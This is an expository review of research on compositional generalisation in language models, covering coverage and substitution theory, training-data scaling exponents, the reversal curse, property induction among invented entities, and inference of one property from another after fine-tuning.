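A transformer computes a vector for each token at each layer. The first two tokens determine an entity's category, so if the model has worked out the category, entities in the same category should have similar vectors by the second token. Chang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They subtracted the average similarity between categories from the average within categories. The difference was 0.50 for inputs with more than three shared contexts, 0.43 for three, 0.28 for one or two, and 0.00 outside coverage.

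Such clusters could be a by-product that the model makes no use of. As a check, the researchers ran the model on one input and replaced a single vector with the corresponding vector from another run, in which the first two tokens named an entity from a different category. If that vector carries the category, the model should now give the answer that belongs to the other category. They scored the effect as

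(*p*ₛ − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

where *p* is the probability of the other category's answer: *p*₀ in the original run, *p*₁ in the other run and *p*ₛ after the swap. A score of 1 means that the swap changed the prediction completely. The clustered vectors at the second token did affect the answer, and the pattern was similar for weak and strong evidence.

A cluster of this kind need not resemble anything with a name. When the model trained only on complete questions, its vector for a category did not resemble its vector for the matching intermediate token. The two did resemble each other when both steps used the same table and training included examples of the first step alone. Researchers who search a model for the word "fish" could therefore miss a category the model uses.

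### The cost in training examples

The theorem in the paper says how the number of training examples must grow with the number of tokens *n* for substitution to reach every recombined input. A rough version of the argument is short. Suppose there are *n* categories with about *n* members each, and *N* training examples drawn at random from the *n*³ possible inputs. Any particular input is then among them with probability *p* = *N*/*n*³. Two members of a category share a question if the training examples include it for both, so on average they share *np*² questions. If this average is small, the probability that they share at least *k* questions is about (*np*²)^*k* / *k*!. Each member has about *n* others in its category, which gives it roughly *n*(*np*²)^*k* / *k*! direct links. For the links to connect the whole category, this number has to be about ln *n*. Leaving out constants and logarithms,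 that means *n*(*np*²)^*k* = 1, and solving for *N* = *n*³*p* gives

*N* ≈ *n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

Chang and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough with high probability. They also proved that when *k* is at least 2, somewhat smaller training sets leave gaps on some tasks of this form. The second result assumes that *k* is larger than the number of questions that have the same answer for two different categories.

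| Shared contexts required (*k*) | Exponent | Growth in examples when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 times |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.3 times |
| very large | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

The number of possible inputs grows eightfold when *n* doubles, so the required fraction of them shrinks. Each of the *n*² entities also needs only *n*^(0.5 − 0.5/*k*) examples on average. With 10,000 questions and 10,000 members in each category, this is about 10 answered questions per entity for *k* = 2 and at most about 100 for larger *k*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. So few are enough because each category has many members, and the learner can carry an answer from one member to another through a chain of them.

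To compare the theorem with real models, the researchers looked for the smallest training set with which a model got more than 99 percent of recombined inputs right within 100 passes of learning its training examples. They repeated this for 50 to 200 tokens. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the two-step task. It was 2.43 for a task that computes two intermediate tokens side by side and then combines them, and 2.58 for three steps in a row. The theorem covers only the two-step task. They also measured the exponents by model size, and for Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token:

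| Model | Two steps | Two side by side | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-2, 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Mamba | 2.00 | | |

The two-step value of 2.26 matches the formula for a learner that requires two shared contexts, but the match is a weak test because nobody knows a model's *k* in advance and the theory allows anything from 2 to 2.5. The measurements are also coarse. The researchers checked that three quarters of each reported training set was too little, so the true threshold could be up to a quarter lower. Errors of that size at 50 and 200 tokens could shift an exponent by as much as 0.2. Mamba's range was even narrower, ending at 100 tokens, because training became unstable beyond that.

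The comparison across model sizes is more persuasive. In the two-step and three-step tasks, the amount of data needed grew about as fast with the number of tokens for a model with 22 times as many parameters. In the side-by-side task, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17, but this could be measurement error. The exponent describes only how fast the amount grows, so a larger model might still need fewer examples for a given number of tokens.

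Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) also found that longer chains require more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, they trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two to four steps, and the data required grew exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with easier examples reduced the extra data needed but did not eliminate it.

The theorem also assumes that all inputs are equally likely to occur in training. In natural text, a rare entity appears in few contexts, so it shares few with other entities. Chang and colleagues suggest that many rare combinations therefore fall outside coverage in practice, even when there is weak, indirect evidence for them.

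### When one input matters twice

Substitution works in these tasks because the category contains everything about the entity that affects the answer. It works much less well when part of the input also affects the answer directly. Suppose a dog's breed and age determine its size class, and the right dose of a medicine depends on the medicine, the size class and the dog's age. A Labrador puppy and an adult terrier may be in the same size class, but one can't be substituted for the other because puppies need a different dose. Within a size class, only dogs of the same age are interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because age affects the answer by two paths, directly and through the size class.

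They built it into the invented task by feeding the second token into both tables. In the ordinary two-step task, each entity has about 50 substitutes in its category. When the second token must match too, each entity has an average of one substitute. GPT-2 failed to reach full accuracy on this version even with 50,000 of the 61,000 available examples for training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way.

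After 36,000 passes through the data, a GPT-2 model reached 96 percent, but it did not form a common representation of each category. The similarity gap was 0.01 when Chang and colleagues grouped entities by category alone and 0.18 when they grouped them by both category and second token. In the dog example, the model would have one representation of "medium-sized" for puppies and another for adults.

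Writing out the intermediate steps, usually called chain of thought, helps with one of these problems more than the other. Chang and colleagues trained models to produce each intermediate token before the answer. For three-step chains, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and chains of two, three and five steps now had nearly the same exponent. Each written step is a separate lookup, so a long chain no longer requires the model to find evidence for every combination. (Training text does the same when it states that a trout is a fish and that it therefore has gills.)

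With path ambiguity, written steps improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, even under conditions where the model completely solved the ordinary two-step task. The model's representations still depended partly on the second token, probably because the written category does not show which other parts of the input will matter again. For example, a learner that knows two dogs are medium-sized still doesn't know whether it can ignore their ages.

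### Reversed facts

Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, a model that has learned that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* (both invented) may be unable to name the film's director. Chang and colleagues treat the reversed question as outside coverage, because sentences in one direction provide no shared context to connect them to it.

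Seeing many other facts in both directions does not solve the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used a small invented world with 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Their models saw nearly every fact in both directions, but saw 200 facts only in the forward direction. A learner that had picked up the general rule could have reversed those 200, but models trained to predict the next token got almost none of them right.

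Training the model to restore words hidden anywhere in the sentence raised accuracy to almost 100 percent in this world. Accuracy fell back to zero if the model never had to restore the entity that answers the reversed question. Even in the successful models, the representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts.

But models trained to predict the next token can partly overcome the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added seemingly uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". After training on both, a one-billion-parameter model answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

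Their proof for a one-layer transformer suggests that substitution explains the improvement. If the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", the sentence about Alice's name is equivalent to "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". "Alice's husband" and "Bob" also share a context, since the name of each is Bob. Swapping one for the other gives "the wife of Bob is Alice", so the reversed question is inside coverage with *k* = 1. This works only if the model represents how the two relations are connected, and random tables exclude that kind of regularity.

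### Regularities that substitution cannot use

The limits of coverage apply to substitution, not to inference in general. In the table of ratios for the trout, the water lily, the raven and the oak, no two rows agree in any column and no two columns agree in any row, so the missing value for trout and gills is outside coverage. A learner can still calculate that value exactly if it uses the fact that two independent attributes generate the table.

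Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalize beyond coverage. A learner can use a general property of an operation, such as the fact that addition gives the same result in either order. It can also learn an operation in one place and reuse it in another. They designed their tasks to exclude both, but natural language has many opportunities for each. They also define equivalence between inputs to a single task, whereas *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares whole tasks by the function they compute.

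*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies small transformers that perform modular addition on numbers given either directly or as the values of variables. The models handled combinations of variables and numbers that were absent from training. They used the same internal component to add both kinds of input, so they did not need to learn a new addition table for each new combination.

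Reuse doesn't always happen on its own, though. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on invented single facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, a model might have to combine the facts that Ada's teacher is Ben and that Ben was born in Oslo to say where Ada's teacher was born. Some facts appeared in training only on their own. The models could use such a fact as the first step of a new question, but their accuracy stayed near chance when it was the second step.

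The researchers traced the failure to the order of the layers. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers look up the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. In a combined question, the lower layers identify Ben, which leaves his birthplace to the upper layers, and they have never learned to look it up. Accuracy improved substantially when the upper and lower halves of the network shared the same weights, which made what either half learned available to the other.

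Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, solved the same problem by changing only the training data. They added a second copy of each individual fact, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position where the second step normally takes place. Accuracy on combinations of facts that had only appeared alone rose from near zero to perfect. The method failed if only those facts received the new format, or if training included no combined questions. The models apparently needed other facts that appeared both in the new format and in combined questions to connect the two.

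When relations have a regular structure, a single fact can also help a model infer many others, whereas each entry in a random table has to be learned separately. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied simple linear networks in which every relation is a shift in space, the same for all entities. Following two relations in turn adds their shifts, and a third relation covers the whole distance in one step. The initial training facts did not determine how the third shift related to the other two, so Rydel added one fact that did. After 2,000 more passes, the networks got between 77 and 100 percent of the withheld combinations right, depending on their depth, compared with 3 to 11 percent without the added fact. Rydel built the networks to treat relations as shifts, whereas a language model would have to learn to do so.

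Transformers discover some regularities of this kind. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained them on worlds in which actions lead from one state to another. If one action undoes another, for instance, where the first leads determines part of what the second does. Models trained on pairs of actions, with the state in between hidden, inferred withheld transitions with an average accuracy of 96 percent when actions undid each other, when their order didn't matter and when one action equalled two others in succession. The transformers failed in worlds where repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training sequences contained the whole cycle.

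## Experiments on whether a property spreads among similar invented entities

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones readily conclude that sparrows have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this category-based property induction. They choose properties like sesamoid bones because few people know which animals have them, so people have to base their judgement about sparrows on how sparrows relate to robins.

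*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) explained such judgements by two kinds of similarity. An inference from one category to another seems stronger the more alike the two are, and the more the first resembles the members of the smallest category that contains both. The smallest familiar category that contains both robins and sparrows is birds, and robins are much like other birds. For robins and whales it is animals, and robins resemble animals in general much less. A model based on these two similarities accounted for 13 patterns in people's judgements.

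The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed also extend a new property mainly to similar items, but they receive a complete list of each item's properties. A language model receives only sentences, and often nothing in them indicates that two entities belong to the same category.

### Real animals with invented properties

In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models that learn by restoring hidden words in a sentence. They first fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, to judge sentences such as "a cat has fur" true or false. The test sentences used properties absent from this fine-tuning, so the models had to draw on what they had learned from ordinary text. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.78 or 0.79, compared with 0.66 for chance.

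Reporting bias complicated even this step. The sentences came from a collection of properties that 123 people had listed for everyday things. They had listed a mouth for only 6 of the 152 animals. Earlier researchers had treated unlisted properties as false, which would mean that the other 146 animals have no mouth, so Misra and colleagues revised the collection before using it.

They then taught each model a new fact, such as "a robin can dax", and measured how likely it was to judge the same sentence true of other animals. All three models extended the property more strongly within the robin's category than outside it, even when the animals outside it were the ones with the most similar word vectors. Six animals, including the dolphin and the hippo, shared more of their listed properties with another category than with their own. The models still extended a new property more within the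 animal's own category, for example from a dolphin to other mammals more than to fish.

The models had already been trained on text about dolphins, though, and some of it presumably called them mammals. Misra and colleagues could not control which pairings of real animals and properties appeared in the training text, and they did not settle where the preference came from. Judging sentences true or false is also a different task from predicting the next word.

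Misra's dissertation, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, compared 19 models with human ratings of how typical a member is of its category. When the models extended a new property from one member to the whole category, their behaviour correlated only modestly with the ratings.

### Eight invented entities in a tree

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented the entities as well as the properties, and kept next-word prediction as the only training task. Their world has eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". A tree divides the eight into two groups of four, and each group of four into two pairs. Each entity has six shared properties: two common to all eight, two to its group of four and two to its pair.

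The text only pairs entities with properties, using 30 sentence patterns to produce sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" or "Research confirms that bisder gruffles deakly". It never mentions the tree or names a category, so the categories are implicit in which entities share properties.

On top of these shared properties, seven of the eight entities have one property of their own. One is the probe, a property that the text states for one entity and withholds from the other member of its pair, the target. The other six are controls. If bisder has the probe and ruper is the target, the design looks like this:

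| Entity | Shared properties in common with ruper | Property of its own |
|---|---|---|
| bisder | 6 | the probe, "chubbles bragely" |
| the other two in ruper's group of four | 4 | one control each |
| the four in the other group | 2 | one control each |
| ruper | | none |

The experiment tests whether a model that learned the property "bragely" for the invented entity bisder also gives it to another invented entity, ruper. Doing so would be analogy rather than composition, because "bragely" has no meaning that the model could combine with anything it has learned about ruper.

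Sobotka and colleagues mixed these sentences into the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its original training. For Pythia, the checkpoint was usually from about a third of the way through. The rest of the training data was the ordinary text that came next in the original training. For the first 5,000 of 10,000 further steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained facts about the invented world. Excluding padding, these facts made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens.

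### Measuring the spread

Each property consists of a verb and an adverb. When scoring, the researchers supply the verb, as in "ruper chubbles", and compare the probabilities of adverbs with the same number of tokens. Supplying the verb makes all the candidates plausible continuations and reduces the influence of names that resemble real words, such as "cokol", which is close to the Czech word for falcon.

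They call the resulting measure the induction advantage. If *E* is the target, *P* the probe, *C*ᵢ the control properties, |*C*| their number and *f* one of |*F*| sentence patterns, the measure is

*A* = (1/|*F*|) Σ_*f* [ log *p*(*P* | *f*(*E*)) − (1/|*C*|) Σ_*i* log *p*(*C*ᵢ | *f*(*E*)) ]

The measure is the log probability that the target has its partner's property, minus the average log probability that the target has the property of an entity outside the pair. This difference is averaged over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which never occur in training.

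Suppose a model gives "bragely" a probability of 0.08 after "ruper chubbles" in one pattern, and gives each of the six control adverbs 0.02. The difference is log 0.08 − log 0.02 = log 4, or about 1.39. If all seven adverbs have the same probability in a second pattern, the difference is 0. The average over the two patterns is 0.69, which means the partner's property is twice as probable as a control on geometric average.

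The measure depends only on ratios. Probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 would also give 1.39, so a high value doesn't mean that the model would complete the sentence with "bragely". The average also combines the controls of ruper's two closer relatives with those of its four distant ones, so it can't show whether the property spreads more to the closer ones.

### What the models learned

Sobotka and colleagues report full learning curves for two models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. In both, three probabilities rose during training and then separated. The probability of the probe for the entity that had it in the text (recall) was highest, followed by the probability of the probe for the target and then the probability of a control for the target. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the two probabilities for the target became indistinguishable. The facts about the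 probe and controls were still in the text, so the spelling of the names or the position of the sentences can't have caused the earlier difference between them.

The models' vectors for the entities also reflected the categories. Two entities' vectors became more similar the more properties the entities shared, as the linear-network theory predicts. A clustering method then joined the eight vectors into four pairs, the pairs into two groups and the groups into one tree. This recovered the true tree perfectly from OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from Pythia 160M, but not from the same models before they read the invented facts. Eight entities can form 315 trees of this shape, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. Because the method always produces a balanced tree, the experiment shows that the vectors contain the right groupings, but not that they contain the tree's shape. It also doesn't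 show that the predictions depend on these groupings. Swapping vectors between runs, as Chang and colleagues did with their random tables, would test that.

When training continued on ordinary text alone, without the facts, both recall of the facts and the spread within the pair decayed within a few hundred steps.

Earlier categories also made new ones harder to learn. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one tree, then on a second that regrouped the same names. The models gradually lost the first grouping, but their induction advantage on the second remained lower than that of models trained only on the second tree for the same number of steps.

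They also tested facts that appear only in a prompt. They trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on the shared properties alone, then gave the models a prompt listing the probe and control properties of the other entities. After a few repetitions of the list, both models assigned the target its partner's property more strongly than a control property. The prompt did not say which entities belonged together, so the models must have used the categories they had learned in training.

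In another test, the prompt described a different tree, in which the probe's owner had a different partner. With enough repetitions, the property spread more to the partner in the prompt than to the partner from training. Sobotka and colleagues describe this as a handful of examples overriding what a model learned from far more evidence. But each example listed all the properties in the new tree, which takes dozens of sentences, so a passing remark in a prompt might have much less effect.

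The invented world is much tidier than the real one, with eight entities, perfectly balanced groups, and no exceptions like the flightless penguin or the fish-like dolphin. It also has no reporting bias, because the text states every shared property for every entity that has it. Each run measures only one target, and most results average three runs with new vocabularies. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier tree to weaken the effect rather than reverse it, but they have not tested this.

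### Larger models generalised less

The induction advantage was lower in the larger Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and lower in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B. All the models saw the same invented facts equally often. The trend was clearest between the smallest and largest models. Later checkpoints of the same model, which had trained on more ordinary text, mostly acquired a stronger induction advantage than earlier ones.

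Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that representing the categories would do little to reduce their errors. A smaller model memorises individual pairings more slowly, so it reduces its errors sooner by learning what the members of a category have in common.

They checked two predictions of this explanation in the Pythia models. Larger models memorised the probe faster and had a lower induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps. These results fit the explanation but show only that the two trends occur together. To test whether faster memorising weakens induction, one would have to slow memorising in a large model and see whether the induction advantage recovers.

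The models in this comparison differed in learning rate as well as size. Each kept the learning rate of its original training run, which sets how much the weights change at each step. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the peak rate was 0.001 for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.0002 for the one with 1.4 billion. A lower rate normally slows memorising, so it is unlikely to explain why the larger models memorised faster. But it also delays the learning of categories, so it could account for part of the fall in the induction advantage. Sobotka and colleagues fixed the learning rate when they compared checkpoints, so that result doesn't have this problem.

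In *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private data, Pythia 1B appeared to memorise less than Pythia 70M when its learning rate was ten times lower. When all sizes used the same settings, size mostly changed how fast the models memorised.

The design of the invented world allows another explanation. In the three pairs that don't include the target, each entity has a control property that its partner doesn't share. A model could learn from this that every entity chubbles in its own way, and so have no reason to expect ruper to chubble like bisder. If larger models learned this regularity sooner, their induction advantage would be lower because they had drawn a conclusion that the text supports. Giving both entities in each of those three pairs the same adverb would help to separate this explanation from the memorising one.

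The amount of information is also too small for storage alone to explain the trend. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that a model memorises more as its dataset grows, up to a point. Beyond that point it memorises less about individual items, presumably because it has filled its capacity and replaces details with more general knowledge. But the invented world contains only 55 pairings, 48 for the shared properties and 7 for the probe and controls. Even at a generous 100 bits each, they would take up 5,500 bits. Other researchers estimate that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter, which gives the smallest Pythia model a capacity of some 140 million bits. Ordinary text also uses that capacity, but any pressure on small models to generalise here probably comes from how fast they can learn the facts, as Sobotka and colleagues suggest, rather than how many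 they can hold.

### Other evidence on size

Few studies compare model sizes on facts absent from training, and none of those below repeats the experiment with pairs of similar entities. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They trained models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two entities by a relation. The models then had to choose among ten options to complete links that were missing from the training data but followed from other facts. For instance, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. This task requires combining facts about different relations, whereas Sobotka and colleagues test whether one property spreads between similar entities.

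Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, loss on the missing facts fell with model size at first and then rose again. All the models had the same learning rate, so differences in learning rate cannot explain the rise. At their best points in training, the larger models could match the best smaller ones. They were therefore capable of the inference, but in this setting they did worse because training went on too long for them.

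This may still be consistent with the result from the invented tree, where larger models already had a lower advantage in the first 1,000 steps. Those steps may already be late in training for such a small set of facts. Every batch contained every invented fact, so the models had seen each one at least 1,000 times by step 1,000. In the synthetic graphs of Wang and colleagues, 10,000 steps amount to only about 100 passes through 100,000 facts.

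Wang and colleagues also estimated how large a model needs to be. They define the graph search entropy, a measure of how much information one encounters by wandering through the graph from fact to fact:

*H* = *N*ₑ · (log λ + *H*ᵣ)

Here *N*ₑ is the number of entities, λ measures how many onward links an entity typically has, and *H*ᵣ is the uncertainty about which relation comes next. The smallest model that reached the best performance had about 124 parameters per bit of this entropy. If the invented tree has an entropy of around 100 bits, a model would need only about 12,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than the smallest Pythia model has. This estimate is very rough, because the formula comes from much larger graphs and from models trained only on those graphs, but it suggests that all the models Sobotka and colleagues compared were far larger than the task required.

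Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found a similar trend in tiny models trained on single-digit addition and subtraction. They withheld the four expressions that combine 5 and 7. A model with 1,460 parameters solved all four on each of ten attempts, while three models with between 5,260 and 10.6 million parameters solved none. The smallest of these three had solved a couple of the withheld additions early in training but soon lost the ability. The model with 1,460 parameters also failed when the training data included facts about capital cities. Four expressions built from one pair of numbers are little evidence for a general law, and even the model that had solved them got no additions right when the problems included numbers from 10 to 19.

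*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could predict some facts about companies they had never seen, such as the longitude of a company whose name contained a region. The loss on unseen facts fell as the number of training facts grew, following a power law. The researchers compared only two model sizes on this test, 30 million and 44 million parameters, and found similar trends in both.

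The clearest opposing evidence comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and varied how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Experiments with simpler networks suggest that a small network learns a little each time a rare task appears, but loses it because the common tasks keep changing the same weights. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks thoroughly. Those tasks then cause only small changes to its weights, so it can retain what it learned about the rare task until the next example.

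Sobotka and colleagues largely removed this advantage by putting every fact in every batch, which gave the small models no time to forget. In preliminary experiments with sparser schedules, the models failed to memorise even the stated facts, so they had nothing to generalise from. Sobotka and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on Pythia 160M with 1,024 sequences per batch instead of 32, which reduced the invented text to about 0.1 percent of the tokens. The probe still spread more within the pair than the controls did from outside it, though the difference took longer to develop. However, this run still put every fact in every batch and did not compare model sizes. If the facts appeared as irregularly as rare facts do in real text, the small models might not retain them at all, and the trend with size could reverse.

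## Fine-tuning experiments on inferring one property from another

Sobotka and colleagues gave bisder and ruper six shared properties before testing whether a model would extend a seventh from one to the other. But a single property is often enough to infer another. Someone who knows only that Raul lives in Paris will guess that he speaks French. To test whether language models do the same, researchers fine-tune a trained model on short sentences about invented people. The sentences give everyone's city but only a few people's languages, and the model then has to say what the others speak.

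| | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Paris | French |
| Bruno | Berlin | German |
| Raul | Paris | |

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) showed that models can infer one property from another. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models correctly answered "Japanese" when asked what language the people in John Doe's city speak. The researchers attribute this to structures that models learn in pretraining and later use to draw on newly stored facts.

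This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, so called because the facts needed for the answer are not in the prompt. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 for recalling such facts, and later studies found that models also connected separate things they had learned. Some of these connections went far beyond the training examples. For instance, a model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names also behaved in other ways as if it were living in that century.

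### True links and arbitrary links

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the link between two properties has to be true for a model to infer one from the other. They invented 100 people and assigned 20 to each of five cities. The training sentences stated everyone's city but gave the language of only four people per city. They then tested the models on the languages of the other 80 people.

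In four other versions, the link between the two properties was arbitrary. One version gave each city the wrong language, so everyone in Paris spoke Mandarin. In the others, a person's country of birth determined their programming language, their profession determined a colour they disliked, and their sport determined the music they listened to.

The score is the mean rank of the right answer. For each person, the model ranks ten candidates, the five cities and the five languages, from most to least probable, starting at rank 0. If French comes first for three residents of Paris and third for another, the mean rank is (0 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5. Ranking all ten candidates at random would give 4.5 on average. A model that has learned only that the answer is a language, and ranks the five languages first in the same order for everyone, would score 2.

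| | City, true language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, disliked colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models almost always ranked the true language first. They also learned most of the arbitrary links to some extent, since 17 of those 20 scores are below 2. Some of the 17, such as OLMo's 1.84 for professions and colours, are weak evidence. This is especially because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and link and reported the one with the best test score. Qwen's 4.55 is no better than a random ranking of the ten candidates, and its standard error of 2.33 means the three runs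 differed widely.

The models also had an advantage on the true link because they already knew that people in Paris speak French. They could have answered correctly without seeing any invented person's language. For the arbitrary links, they had only the four examples per group.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 500 real people from a question-answering dataset. They randomly linked ten birthplaces to ten sports and stated the sport for half the people. The scores ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a model that had learned only that the answer was a sport. Llama's score of 2.29 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 4.26.

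### Why the same inference can be right or wrong

Huang and colleagues argue that a single mechanism produces both the correct inferences and the invented facts. The training sentences do not show which links are true. All four people in Paris whose language the model saw spoke French, and all four people born in Brazil whose programming language it saw used, say, Assembly. In the training sentences, nobody outside Paris spoke French and nobody born outside Brazil used Assembly. A learner with no other knowledge should expect both patterns to continue. If it starts by treating every possible proportion of French speakers in Paris as equally likely, then after seeing four out of four speak French, it should give the next resident a 5/6 probability of speaking it.

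A learner with general knowledge should treat the two cases differently. People who live in the same city need a common language, but programmers born in the same country have no reason to use the same programming language. The models scored better on the true link, so they seem to have used some knowledge of this kind, but they still learned the arbitrary links.

It is debatable whether to call this hallucination. In the invented world, the arbitrary link held for everyone whose programming language the text gave, and the test scored answers that followed the link as correct. The same behaviour is harmful when the link is a coincidence in a small set of real facts. If a company fine-tunes a model on its staff records and the only four Brazilians with a listed programming language all use Assembly, the model may say that a fifth uses Assembly when that person never has.

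### How a small nuclear norm fills an empty cell

To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer. Its input is a person and a relation, either "lives in" or "speaks", and it gives every possible answer a score. The score is the sum of two weights, one for the person and one for the relation:

score(French | Raul, speaks) = *W*(French, Raul) + *W*(French, speaks)

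The weights for "speaks" can favour languages over cities, but they are the same for every person. To rank French above German for Raul, the model therefore needs a suitable weight *W*(French, Raul), although the training text never mentions Raul's language.

A transformer stores the table *W* as the product of two matrices. The value matrix turns each person into a vector, the output matrix has a vector for each answer, and multiplying the two vectors gives the weight, as in word2vec. Theorists often merge the two matrices into one, because the merged model can compute the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four. The training text gave both properties for only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right answers for the other 60 people.

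In the merged model, each entry of *W* is a separate weight. No training sentence distinguishes French from German for Raul, so the two entries stay equal and the model can only guess. In the other version, learning that Raul lives in Paris changes his whole vector, making it more like Alice's, which also gives French a high score.

The proof makes this precise by identifying which tables gradient descent leads to, among the many that fit the training data. After a model has learned all its training examples, further training keeps enlarging its weights, since larger scores bring the probabilities of the right answers closer to 1. Meanwhile, the proportions between the weights approach those of a solution to the simpler problem of finding the smallest weights that make every right answer score at least 1 higher than every wrong one.

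The size of the weights is the sum of the squares of whatever numbers the model trains. In the merged model these are the entries of *W*, and the square root of the sum is called the Frobenius norm. With separate matrices, they are the entries of the two factors. The smallest possible value of half their sum, over all ways of writing *W* as a product, is the nuclear norm of *W*. This is the sum of its singular values, which are the strengths of the patterns in its singular value decomposition:

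‖*W*‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

Minimising the nuclear norm favours tables made of few patterns, and low-rank tables of word counts can be completed for the same reason. A table with two people is enough to show the effect. Suppose the training data fix three weights at 1 and leave the fourth, *x*, open:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *x* |

For a table of this size, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which gives √(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|).

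| *x* | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 and 0.28 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.28 and 0.22 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the cell stays at 0. The nuclear norm is smallest at 1, where Raul's row equals Alice's and a single pattern describes the whole table. Any other value requires a second pattern, which adds more to the nuclear norm than any decrease in the first pattern's contribution removes.

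Now suppose *a* people have both properties in the text and *b* people have only the city. If all the empty cells have the same value *x*, between 0 and 1, the square of the nuclear norm is

2*a* + *b* + *bx*² + 2√(*ab*) (1 − *x*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives *x* = √(*a*/*b*) if *a* is smaller than *b*. Otherwise, the minimum is at *x* = 1. Huang and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for the full model. For people whose language is missing from the text, the right language scores at least min(√(*a*/*b*), 1) higher than every wrong answer.

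| Share of people seen with both properties | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% or more | 1.00 |

Under the formula, any share above zero gives the right language some lead, so the inference has no minimum share. The lead depends only on the ratio, so four people out of 20 give the same lead as 400 out of 2,000. The formula also does not include whether the link is true, so a coincidence and a real regularity give the same lead.

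A learner that relies on substitution could make the same inference by swapping Raul for Alice, if it needed only one shared context (*k* = 1).

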